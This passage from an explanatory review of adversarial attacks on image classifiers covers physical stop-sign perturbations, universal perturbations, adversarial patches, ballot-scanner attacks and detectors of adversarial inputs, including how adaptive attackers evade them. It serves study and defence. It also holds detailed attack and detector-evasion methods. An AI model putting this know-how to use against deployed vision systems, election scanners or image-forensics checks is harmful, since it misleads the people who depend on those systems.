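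The main limitation is that the researchers cut the sign out of every image by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random cropping, the rectangles produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. These rates rise to 90% and 100% if any wrong label counts as a success.

### From a cropped sign to a whole scene

A car's software has to find a sign before it can label it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

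They argue that cropping an image tightly and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the image reaches the classifier. An object detector places its boxes less precisely, so a pattern has to work wherever it falls inside the box. The sign classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few altered pixels have more effect. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had set out to attack only classifiers.

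Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) managed it themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They created patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a sign. Then they printed three of the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. Faster R-CNN still detected the sign in 65% and 43% of the frames with the two milder patterns, close to the 58% and 48% for an unaltered sign nearby. With the most extreme pattern, it detected the sign in 37% of the frames, compared with 74% for the unaltered sign.

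Even this pattern's effect depended on the background. Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames against trees, but in 48 of the 51 closest frames against the sky, slightly more often than it detected the unaltered sign. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that Eykholt and colleagues' original perturbations were too weak to fool object detectors, and extends their method to make a stop sign disappear from a detector's output.

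Lu and colleagues were therefore right that the existing attacks did not threaten a complete sign-recognition system. But attackers can optimise a pattern to keep working as the camera moves, which makes the pattern more conspicuous.

### Why more views need a larger perturbation

A perturbation that works over a wide range of views also works over any narrower range within it. The smallest perturbation that works over the wide range is therefore at least as large as the smallest for the narrow range, and usually larger.

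How much larger the perturbation must be depends on how similar the classifier's gradients are across the views. Suppose the score in each view changes in proportion to the perturbation, and the gradients in k views are at right angles to one another. The shortest perturbation that shifts all k scores by a given amount is then √k times as long as the one needed for a single view, so 100 such views would require ten times the length. Neighbouring views have similar gradients, so they add less to the required length. If two views had exactly opposite gradients, no perturbation could work in both.

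Lu, Sibai and Fabry measured the trade-off with videos of a face. A small perturbation hid the face from an object detector in all 60 frames used to compute it, but in a new video the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 frames. A large perturbation reduced that to 1 of 20.

Larger, coarser patterns also withstand the processing described in the previous section. When the researchers shrank images to half size and then enlarged them, Faster R-CNN again detected all ten signs that had been altered for a single image. For one of the patterns built from many frames, the same processing raised detections only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames.

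People can see a perturbation that large. Gilmer and colleagues call the sticker-covered stop signs "far from subtle" and point out that putting a bag over a sign or knocking it down takes less expertise. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over and some intersections never had one. The classifier is still vulnerable, but their objection makes the stop sign a poor example of a threat that only a fooling attack could create.

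### Printable colours and smooth patterns

A printer cannot produce every colour that a screen can, and a perturbation may depend on the missing ones. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, met this problem when they printed patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition. They introduced the non-printability score, which is the NPS in Eykholt and colleagues' objective:

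NPS = sum over colours p in the perturbation of ( |p − p₁| · |p − p₂| · … · |p − pₙ| )

The printer can reproduce the colours p₁ to pₙ. If p matches any of them, one factor is zero, so the penalty is zero. If a printer could make only black (0) and white (1), the penalty would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for mid-grey and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a light grey of 0.9, so the optimiser would push greys towards black or white.

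This works if the printer is consistent. Athalye and colleagues' 3D printer was not, so they treated colour error as another random condition to average over. They expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of its colours, would allow a smaller perturbation. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) takes the second approach, using a measured range of printer colours to design decals for aerial images.

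Another common penalty favours smooth patterns by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ ( |δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁| )

If half the pixels in an 8-by-8 block go up by ε and half go down, the penalty depends on their arrangement. In a checkerboard, all 112 neighbouring pairs differ by 2ε, and these differences add up to a penalty of 224ε. With the raised pixels on the left and the lowered ones on the right, only eight pairs differ, and the penalty is 16ε. The penalty therefore steers the optimiser towards large patches of one colour, which a printer reproduces more reliably and a camera can see from farther away.

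### Distance, light and movement

Distance weakens a finely detailed pattern because each camera pixel averages a larger area of it. A sign that is 200 pixels wide at 5 feet is only 25 pixels wide at 40 feet, so each pixel covers what was an 8-by-8 block at 5 feet. If the attack moved each value in that block up or down by ε at random, the average typically moves by only ε/8. A patch of a single colour keeps its full strength until the whole patch is smaller than a pixel. But large patches leave fewer ways to arrange a pattern, and the attacker has to find one that also works close up.

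Making the whole picture brighter or darker did little to weaken the attacks in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, and the turtle was still classified as a rifle in photographs with very different lighting. A shadow or reflection that covers part of an object, however, changes the pattern the camera records. Eykholt and colleagues did not control the light in their tests, so their success rates cannot be broken down by weather or time of day.

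Motion blur averages neighbouring points along the direction of movement, which removes fine detail much as distance does. A test at up to 20 miles per hour is therefore weak evidence of whether a sign beside a motorway would fool a passing camera.

*AdvScene* (2026), a paper on adversarial patches, still lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing errors and sensor noise as the central difficulty for physical attacks, and describes the evaluation of these attacks as limited.

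### Recent tests on signs and ballots

A realistic test is hard to arrange. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, places its perturbation along the edge of a traffic sign, builds it using GTSRB-CNN and tests whether photographs of the printed sign also fool other classifiers. It reports some robustness to changes in distance and angle. But the signs were printed on A4 paper, as in Lu and colleagues' first experiment, so the test distances don't match those from which a driver would see a real sign.

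A scanner removes most of these difficulties because it keeps distance, angle and light nearly constant. Several recent papers study classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), the attacker controls the ballot printer, and the test includes aligning the scanned page and correcting its colours. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compares six attacks, using a laser printer and up to 96 bubbles per page.

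*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests attackers who cannot see inside the classifier. It runs eight attacks on eight classifiers with 500 printed examples for each pairing, or 32,000 in all, compared with 102 images per experiment for Kurakin and colleagues. Printing and scanning the same image twice gives different results, so the researchers use a separate network to remove noise from each scan before classification, and a perturbation must survive that step too. Each bubble image is only 40 by 50 pixels, so an attack can combine far fewer small changes than in a photograph.

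## Can an attack be prepared before the image is known?

The attacker could study the turtle, the road signs and the ballots in advance, but often that isn't possible. An attacker facing a live camera has no time to compute a perturbation for each frame, and someone who puts a sticker on a table doesn't know what else will be in the picture. Both need an attack that they can prepare beforehand and that works on images they have never seen.

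An attacker can prepare an attack before knowing the image in two main ways. A universal perturbation is a single faint change that fools a classifier on most images the attacker adds it to. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that changes the classification of a scene containing it.

### The shortest way across a boundary

The first method for computing universal perturbations builds on an attack on single images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of using up a fixed budget. For each rival class k, let fₖ be the current label's lead in score over k, and let gₖ be the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixels. If the lead fell in a straight line, it would reach zero at a distance of fₖ/‖gₖ‖, where ‖gₖ‖ is the length of the gradient. DeepFool picks the rival with the smallest distance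 and takes the step

r = −( fₖ / ‖gₖ‖² ) · gₖ

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values (0.6, 0.8), and the classifier labels it "dog". The lead over "fox" is 2, with gradient (1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. The lead over "cat" is 3, with gradient (3, 4), which has length 5. "Fox" is the closer rival in score, but its boundary is 2/2 = 1 away, while the boundary with "cat" is only 3/5 = 0.6 away. DeepFool therefore steps towards "cat":

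r = −(3/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.36, −0.48)

This moves the image to (0.24, 0.32) and changes the lead by 3 × (−0.36) + 4 × (−0.48) = −3, which brings it to zero.

The boundaries of a deep network curve, so one step usually misses, and DeepFool recomputes the gradients and steps again. Suppose the "dog" region were everything outside a circle of radius 0.5 around (0, 0), with a lead of x₁² + x₂² − 0.25. The same starting image would be at a distance of 1 from the centre, and three steps would reduce that distance to 0.625, then 0.5125, then 0.5002. Further steps would bring the image closer to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, which moves the image inside the circle, to a distance of 0.49.

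On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length, measured as straight-line distance (the L2 norm), compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This measure favours DeepFool, which tries to minimise it, while the fast gradient sign method doesn't. DeepFool took about 0.8 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time, far too slow for live video.

### One perturbation for many images

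*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) combines many such steps into one perturbation, v. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. If adding v already changes an image's label, v stays as it is. Otherwise DeepFool finds the smallest extra change, Δv, that pushes x + v across a boundary, and the algorithm updates

v ← P( v + Δv )

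where P projects the result back onto the budget, as in projected gradient descent. The algorithm makes several passes through the set and stops when v changes the labels of enough images.

The researchers prepared the attack on 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. They then tested it on all 50,000 validation images. The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes whether or not the original label was correct, ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the attack still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. The attack was untargeted, so the researchers did not choose the new labels, but most of the altered images received one of a few labels.

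One direction works for surprisingly many images. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reasoned that the boundaries near different images must face in similar directions. To check, they collected the shortest perturbation that fooled the network on each of many images, and found that a small number of shared directions accounted for most of these perturbations. A random mixture of the top 100 directions fooled the network on 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as random noise.

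An attacker may not have suitable images at all. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, therefore feed the perturbation to the network by itself and minimise

−log( l₁(δ) · l₂(δ) · … · l_K(δ) )

where lᵢ(δ) is the average output of layer i. This makes every layer respond strongly to the perturbation, so that the response to a real picture gets lost. Multiplying the averages means that one weakly responding layer holds back the whole product.

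The table compares the two methods at the same budget of 10. "Other networks" is the average over the remaining four.

| Network used to build it | With images: same network | With images: other networks | Without images: same network | Without images: other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 51.1% | 81.6% | 41.3% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 50.4% | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.3% | 56.4% | 44.4% |
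| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.2% | 47.1% | 41.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 62.1% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

Going without images weakens the attack much more on the network used to build the perturbation than on other networks. But the second method isn't entirely free of images, because Mopuri and colleagues could stop the optimisation when the fooling rate on a small held-out set of images peaked. Both methods also need full access to the network used to build the perturbation.

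### Universal perturbations on newer networks

These networks are all from the early to mid-2010s. Methods have improved since then, even on the same networks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) slightly adjusts the surrogate's weights and the training images before each update to make the surrogate more confident in the right label, so the perturbation is trained against a model that is harder to fool. With 500 images and a budget of 10, the resulting perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 88.1% of the validation images.

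Vision transformers are only slightly harder to attack than ResNets when the attacker has the model. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports fooling rates of 83.5% to 92.5% on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, compared with 95.4% and 96.4% on two ResNets.

Universal perturbations are much harder to transfer to vision transformers. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), perturbations built on ResNets succeeded on only 12% to 14% of images against vision transformers, while those built on transformers succeeded on 21% to 46% against ResNets. Against a third design, MLP-Mixer, perturbations from every source network succeeded on more than 95% of images, and the paper offers no clear explanation.

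The training method also affects how well these attacks work. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) found that universal perturbations cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 50%, and that of a ResNet-50 first trained on unlabelled images with a method called MoCo v3 by 38%.

An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can again use more surrogates. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) use up to 64 versions of CLIP to build one perturbation with a budget of 12 out of 255. Computing 64 gradients at every step would be slow, so each step uses at most 16 models, favouring those that the perturbation currently fools least. The researchers report that a larger pool of surrogates makes the perturbation transfer better, including to models that caption images or answer questions about them.

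A universal perturbation can also help someone pass off many AI-generated images as photographs. Budhkar and colleagues confined one to a strip of the image, and the classifier accepted about 35% of the generated images as real. They describe this as weaker than optimising each image separately, although one of the two figures they report for the per-image attack is only slightly higher.

### A patch for any scene

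Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their patch replaces part of the picture and can have any colours. They look for the patch p that maximises

E over x, l, t [ log P( y* | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

Here A scales and rotates the patch according to t and pastes it onto the image x at location l. P is the probability the classifier gives to the target label y*. The method is expectation over transformation with the background as one more random condition, so the patch can't depend on any particular scene.

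The researchers built patches for the label "toaster" using five ImageNet networks and tested each patch size on 400 images, at random positions. For a black-box test, they built the patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the patches. They give the success rates only as curves, but Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, say the patch had to cover about 10% of the image for 90% success with white-box access. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35%.

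The patch also worked when printed as a sticker. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put the sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG-16 was one of the five networks used to build the patch. On Demitasse, a phone app they had not designed it for, the patch worked only some of the time and only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they didn't restrict the patch to printable colours.

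*Vision Transformers* (2025) tests patches built on convolutional networks against four vision transformers that decide whether an image shows a person. The transformers missed between 40% and over 99% of the people. Of two transformers with the same design, the one trained on the larger version of ImageNet missed 40%, and the one trained on the usual version missed 66%. Such patches transfer to transformers much better than the universal perturbations from 2021 did, although the two tests used different tasks.

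### A small patch in the corner

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a patch could be if it didn't have to be printed. Their patch is 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or 2% of the area, and they placed it near a corner to avoid covering the main object. They attacked Inception v3 with full access to its gradients. At each step, the optimiser raises the target label's score and lowers the score of whichever label currently scores highest.

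Their first patches each suited one image and one position, and moving such a patch by a single pixel restored the original label. They then built patches for 14 target labels, choosing a random image and position at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had. They tested these patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. Inception v3 gave the target label 74.1% of the time and some wrong label 78.9% of the time. When the patches could contain values outside the valid range, which no image file can store, these rates rose to 89% and 100%.

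Success rates varied a lot by target label. "Baseball" worked as a target on almost every kind of image, while "volcano" rarely did. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture than one with a large overall shape. Success also depended on the original image, and nearly every patch failed on pictures of academic gowns.

These patches are a fifth of the size of Brown and colleagues', but they don't have to survive rotation, changes of scale or printing, and each works only on the network it was built for. *PatchCleanser* (2021) mentions a later method, PatchAttack, that uses reinforcement learning to build patches without access to the model.

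### Faint everywhere or visible in one place

The linear classifier from the first section shows how a patch can have the same effect as a perturbation that covers the whole image. If all the weights are the same size, only the total amount of change matters. A patch that covers 10% of the image and changes its values by 100 levels on average has the same effect as changing every value in the image by 10 levels. At 2% of the area, the equivalent is only 2 levels, so this sum probably doesn't fully explain why the small patches work.

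The larger practical difference between a universal perturbation and a patch is how an attacker delivers them. A universal perturbation has to alter every pixel, which *DPatch* (2018) describes as mostly unfeasible for webcams and self-driving cars. Adding one to a file is easy, but an attacker who uploads their own file already has the image and can compute a stronger perturbation for it. Universal perturbations are therefore useful only to attackers who have many files to process, or who can alter a video stream between the camera and the classifier but have no time to compute a new perturbation. An attacker with a patch needs no access to the digital image. Brown and colleagues point out that one person could build a patch and share it online for others to print.

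People can see a patch, but Brown and colleagues argue that many systems run without anyone checking the images, and that a person who notices the sticker may take it for art.

### Does a patch win by standing out?

A photograph often shows several things, but an ImageNet classifier learns to give only one label. Brown and colleagues think the classifier therefore learns to pick out the most salient object, and that a patch works by being far more salient than any real object. The weak results with the real toaster fit this explanation.

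Karmon and colleagues "repaired" patched images to test whether the patch dominated the network's decision. They followed the network's gradient to change the whole image, a little at a time, until the original label came back, and recorded how much each pixel had changed. If the patch was dominant, they expected most of the change to occur there. In one example, where a patch had made the network label a sports car an "iPod", the repair strengthened the front of the car and left the patch almost unchanged.

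They repeated this for 1,400 images with valid patches and looked for the 42 by 42 window that changed most in each. That window overlapped the patch in only 0.6% of cases when judged by the largest change to any one value, and in 5.4% when judged by the total change. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so by the second measure the largest change was slightly more likely than chance to overlap the patch.

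This is good evidence that the gradient does not single out the patch, but weaker evidence about what causes the error. A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, and a patch can decide the label even if changing it slightly makes little difference. Inception v3 labelled these pictures correctly until the patch appeared, so covering the patch would presumably restore the label in most cases. Brown and colleagues may therefore be right that the patch outweighs the real object, but a defence that uses gradients to find the patch would usually pick out the wrong part of the image.

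## Can a fooling image be both robust and hard to detect?

An adversarial patch is easy to see, and even a faint perturbation usually has to be larger and coarser to survive compression or a camera, which makes it easier to detect. *Making Deep Neural Network Fooling Practical*, the 2018 ICIP paper mentioned in the first section, argues that adversarial examples made robust to distortion differ statistically from the images the classifier learned from, so a simple second classifier can detect them. The paper concludes that robustness alone doesn't make an attack practical, because the images must also get past such a detector.

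If making a fooling image more robust always made it easier to detect, operators would have a general defence, because no attacker could make an image both robust and hard to detect. But the trade-off may hold only for the attacks and detectors tried so far, in which case a better attack might achieve both.

### Two ways to build a detector

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) presents a detector that takes these activations as input. A perturbation too faint to see in the image can still change the activations a lot, since that is how it changes the label.

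Metzen and colleagues first trained a classifier as usual and made an adversarial example from each of its training images. Then they attached a small second network, the detector, to one of the classifier's layers and trained it on both sets of images to output the probability that an image is adversarial. They left the classifier unchanged. The detector worked well on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes, and a detector trained on one attack also recognised similar and weaker attacks. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a partly autonomous system could hand control to a person when the detector flags an image.

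A second design measures how unusual an image looks to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe two tests of this kind by Feinman and colleagues. The first estimates a density, which is high when the image resembles many training images with the same label:

density(x) = (1/N) · Σₛ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Here h(x) is the list of activations in the last layer before the class scores, s runs over the N training images with the label that the classifier gave to x, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose there are only three such training images. If x is 0.5σ, 1σ and 1.5σ away from them, its density is about 0.42. If the distances are 2σ, 2.5σ and 3σ, its density is about 0.007, or 60 times lower. The detector flags any image whose density is below a chosen threshold.

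The second test measures uncertainty. It runs the same image through the network many times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, and calculates

U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

where F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. If two runs both give 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", U is zero. If the second run gives 10% "cat" and 90% "dog", U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The idea is that an ordinary photograph keeps its label whichever units are off, while an adversarial example depends on details that some runs remove. With a threshold of 0.02, this test caught 96% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks on handwritten digits, and fewer than 1% of ordinary digits set it off.

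### When the attacker knows about the detector

Carlini and Wagner retested these three detectors and seven others, all from papers of the previous year. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained weights.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed once Carlini and Wagner replaced the simple attacks with a stronger one, even when the attacker was unaware of the detector. On CIFAR-10, the activation detector had caught 99% of the simple attacks, but it caught only 81% of the stronger ones and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. The density test failed completely on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the photographs they came from. The uncertainty test did much better, catching 75% of the adversarial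 examples on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors against an attacker who knew how both the classifier and the detector worked. For every detector, they found images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector at the same time. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image collections.

Evading the detectors required larger perturbations. For the activation detector, the average straight-line distance from the original image rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, though people still couldn't tell the altered images from the originals. The density test on handwritten digits required a larger increase of 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, and the changes began to show.

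Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. When the attacker trained a copy of the activation detector on different data and attacked the copy, 84% of the images also passed the real one. Larger perturbations raised this to 98%. But the attacker had full access to the classifier, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work for someone who could inspect neither network.

Metzen and colleagues had expected attackers to adapt. They designed an attack on both the classifier and the detector, and retrained the detector as the attack changed. Carlini and Wagner trained their version of the detector on a fixed set of adversarial examples, so their result doesn't directly show whether the retrained detector would have withstood their attack. Metzen and colleagues also pointed out that attackers often see a classifier's output but rarely a detector's, since a company has no reason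 to show users the detector's output.

### Compression, detection and people

All these attackers worked with exact digital images. The 2018 argument is about images that must both evade a detector and survive processing, which is harder. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested whether four black-box attacks could survive JPEG compression, evade automatic detection and go unnoticed by people. The attacks were SimBA, Square Attack, SimBA-DCT (a version of SimBA that adds wave-like patterns instead of changing single pixels) and their own method, ECLIPSE.

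ECLIPSE estimates how changes to a sample of pixel values affect the target label's score. It chooses the pixels with the help of a surrogate, which shows which parts of the picture matter most for the classification. ECLIPSE then blurs the estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together, uses them to alter the image, and keeps the new image if the target's score has risen. It repeats this until the score passes 0.5.

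For the compression and detection tests, the researchers used each attack on 150 photographs of cats, aiming for the label "dog", with a budget of 0.1 on a 0–1 scale. For each attack, they trained a separate detector, a standard statistical classifier called a support vector machine, using each image's mix of coarse and fine patterns.

They measured detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary image. Suppose two adversarial examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary images score 0.5 and 0.1. The adversarial example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

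The last column of the table shows the share of ratings in which the 127 survey participants judged an adversarial example to be unaltered or only slightly altered.

| Attack | Survived JPEG | Median confidence lost | Detector AUC | Share detected | Rated unaltered or slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1% | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.50 | 0.96 | 91% | 8.94% |
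| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 26% | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 47% | 82.34% |

An image "survived" if compression reduced the score for "dog" by less than 0.05. 28 of ECLIPSE's images and 23 of Square Attack's survived, which is only a slight difference. ECLIPSE's advantage is clearer among the images that did not survive, where its "dog" scores usually fell much less than Square Attack's.

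Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE succeeded in 89% of cases after compression, but this figure counts every image whose score for "dog" fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops soon after that score passes 0.5, so an image counted as a success could score only just above 0.2 after compression. The paper doesn't report how many compressed images the classifier still labelled "dog", or which JPEG quality the researchers used.

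The result for SimBA-DCT is surprising because its changes are mostly smooth, and JPEG tends to preserve smooth changes. SimBA-DCT's changes may have been too weak to survive rounding, which would also explain why people seldom noticed them.

The detection results favour ECLIPSE most clearly. The detector for its images had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Square Attack's images were easy to catch because its starting pattern left traces in the fine detail. The detector caught 26% of SimBA's images, and four out of five of the images it flagged were fooling images, so Panebianco and colleagues go too far when they describe SimBA's images as also indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

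They then removed the blurring from ECLIPSE. Only one of the 150 images survived compression, the detector's AUC rose to 0.68, and the median number of queries rose from 8,125 to 12,870. So blurring made the images both more robust and harder to detect, the combination sought in the 2018 paper. But when people compared versions made with and without blurring, more than half found the blurred perturbation easier to see.

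The study covers one pair of classes, one target network and a simple detector. A detector based on activations might have caught ECLIPSE's images. The survey also used a smaller budget, 0.05, so no set of images went through all three tests. The detector examined only finished images, whereas a defence that tracks queries would receive thousands of near-copies of the same cat.

### What people notice

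The survey shows that the perturbation budget is a poor stand-in for visibility, though most attacks use it as one. All four attacks had the same budget of 0.05, about 13 levels out of 255, yet the share of ratings in the two lowest categories ranged from 8.94% to 82.34%. More than half of the participants found the changes made by SimBA and Square Attack "very much visible".

Part of the gap may come from attacks that didn't change every pixel by the full amount allowed. The arrangement of the changes also matters. Brightening a whole photograph by 13 levels looks like a slightly longer exposure. Raising a random half of the pixels by 13 levels and lowering the rest by the same amount covers a clear sky in speckles. Both changes are the same size, whether measured by the largest change to any pixel value or by straight-line distance.

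Participants rated each picture from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). Those who didn't know what an adversarial example was gave higher scores to everything, including unaltered photographs. The survey therefore measured suspicion as well as visibility, and people who aren't looking for alterations would probably notice fewer. The researchers think most participants were under 30, because they had advertised the survey on a student mailing list and social media.

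A limit on perturbation size can also rule out changes that people wouldn't mind. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) did not try to keep the perturbation small. They used an image generator to add a second object, the "carrier", to the background of a picture, then altered the whole picture to make a classifier label it as a chosen target. In one example, the subject is a cat, the carrier is a minivan and the target is "ambulance". The attack can make some of its changes to the minivan, so it distorts the cat less. ResNet-50, to which the attack had full access, gave this picture a 97.80% probability of being an ambulance.

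The researchers made 5,400 such images by combining 20 subjects, 30 targets, three kinds of carrier and three versions of the attack. Three people looked at each image and chose its main subject from four labels, one of which was the attacker's target. The majority chose the original subject for 5,398 images (99.96%). Adding a minivan behind a cat would exceed any normal perturbation budget, but people still saw the cat as the main subject.

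This doesn't show that people found the images normal, because nobody asked whether they looked altered. In some cases, it is also debatable whether the classifier was wrong. For a third of the images, the researchers asked the generator for a carrier from the target class, such as a castle behind a teapot, so a classifier that answers "castle" has named something in the image. The attack also transferred best to other classifiers with these carriers. In one version of the attack, the target appeared among those classifiers' top five labels 52.13% of the time, compared with 3.00% when the carrier was a different kind of object.

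Whether a change is visible therefore depends on what the person is checking for. A moderator checking what an image shows may accept one that a forensic examiner would reject at once.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Operators who can't have people check every image need an automatic detector, and attacks are rare enough to make even a good one hard to use. Suppose one image in 100,000 is an attack, and the detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of ordinary images. Out of a million images, it flags all 10 attacks and about 10,000 ordinary images:

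share of flagged images that are attacks = 10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each flagged image would need almost 28 hours to find the 10 attacks. For half of the flagged images to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be a thousand times lower, at 0.001%.

Published tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than this. Judging from the accuracy figures that Panebianco and colleagues report, about one image in eight in their detection test was adversarial. In that test, 99% of the images flagged by the Square Attack detector were attacks, which works out to roughly one false alarm per 760 ordinary images. If only one image in 100,000 were an attack, a million images would contain 10 attacks. The same detector would catch nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The activation detector that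 Carlini and Wagner retested would catch eight and raise 280,000 false alarms.

A detector can be highly accurate and still miss almost every attack. The detector for ECLIPSE caught 1% of the attacks but still classified 87% of images correctly, because most images were ordinary and it passed nearly all of them. If one image in 100,000 were an attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

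Operators can reduce the number of false alarms by sending flagged images to a second automatic test. If the two tests' false alarms were independent, a second test with a 1% false-alarm rate would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100. In practice, an unusual photograph may well trigger both. The tolerable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. An upload service can run a slower classifier on 1% of its images with fairly little extra computation, but a car could not hand control to its driver after every alarm, because at 30 frames per second a 1% false-alarm rate means one flagged frame about every three seconds.

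A larger share of the same detector's alarms are correct when attacks are more common. If one image in 100 is an attack, half of the alarms are correct. Attacks might be that common where people have a lot to gain from fooling a particular check.

### Is the trade-off a law?

Among the four attacks that Panebianco and colleagues compared, more robust images weren't consistently easier to detect. Square Attack fits the 2018 argument, since its images were among the most robust and the detector caught nearly all of them. But ECLIPSE's images were at least as robust and the detector missed them, while SimBA-DCT's were both fragile and fairly easy to detect. Four attacks are too few to establish a general pattern, but even one exception rules out a strict tradeoff between robustness and avoiding detection for this detector.

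*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to doubt a law. The method takes the direction in which DeepFool, the minimal attack from the previous section, would move the image, smooths that direction, and moves the image along it far enough to cross the boundary. A smoothed direction is less efficient, so the perturbation has to be longer. With light smoothing, it was about twice as long as DeepFool's on two ImageNet networks.

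The larger perturbations did better against defences. The defence MagNet uses a learned model of natural images to pull each input back towards them, so it should work best against images that have moved far from the training data. Dabouei and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with attacks that weren't designed to evade it. DeepFool fooled the classifier on 8.9% of images. The smooth attack fooled it on 46.4%, rising to 65.5% with more smoothing and falling to 52.6% with more still. They attribute the fall to the larger perturbation. Up to a point, then, a larger perturbation can leave an image closer to MagNet's model of natural images.

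Dabouei and colleagues also argue that people notice smooth perturbations less, and that an attacker could pass them off as shadows. They support this with example images rather than a survey, whereas people who compared the two versions of ECLIPSE mostly found the blurred one more visible. Both observations may be right, because the two attacks blur in different ways and to different degrees. Robustness and low visibility have also improved together in at least one other setting. *Practical Inference-Time Attacks* reports training a network to design spectacle frames that fool face recognition more reliably than earlier frames and attract less attention.

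A seemingly basic difference between adversarial and ordinary images can turn out to be a quirk of the dataset. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that relied on unusual activity in directions along which handwritten digits hardly vary. The activity came from the border of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame whose pixels are almost always exactly zero, and attacks had made some of those pixels slightly brighter. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such frame.

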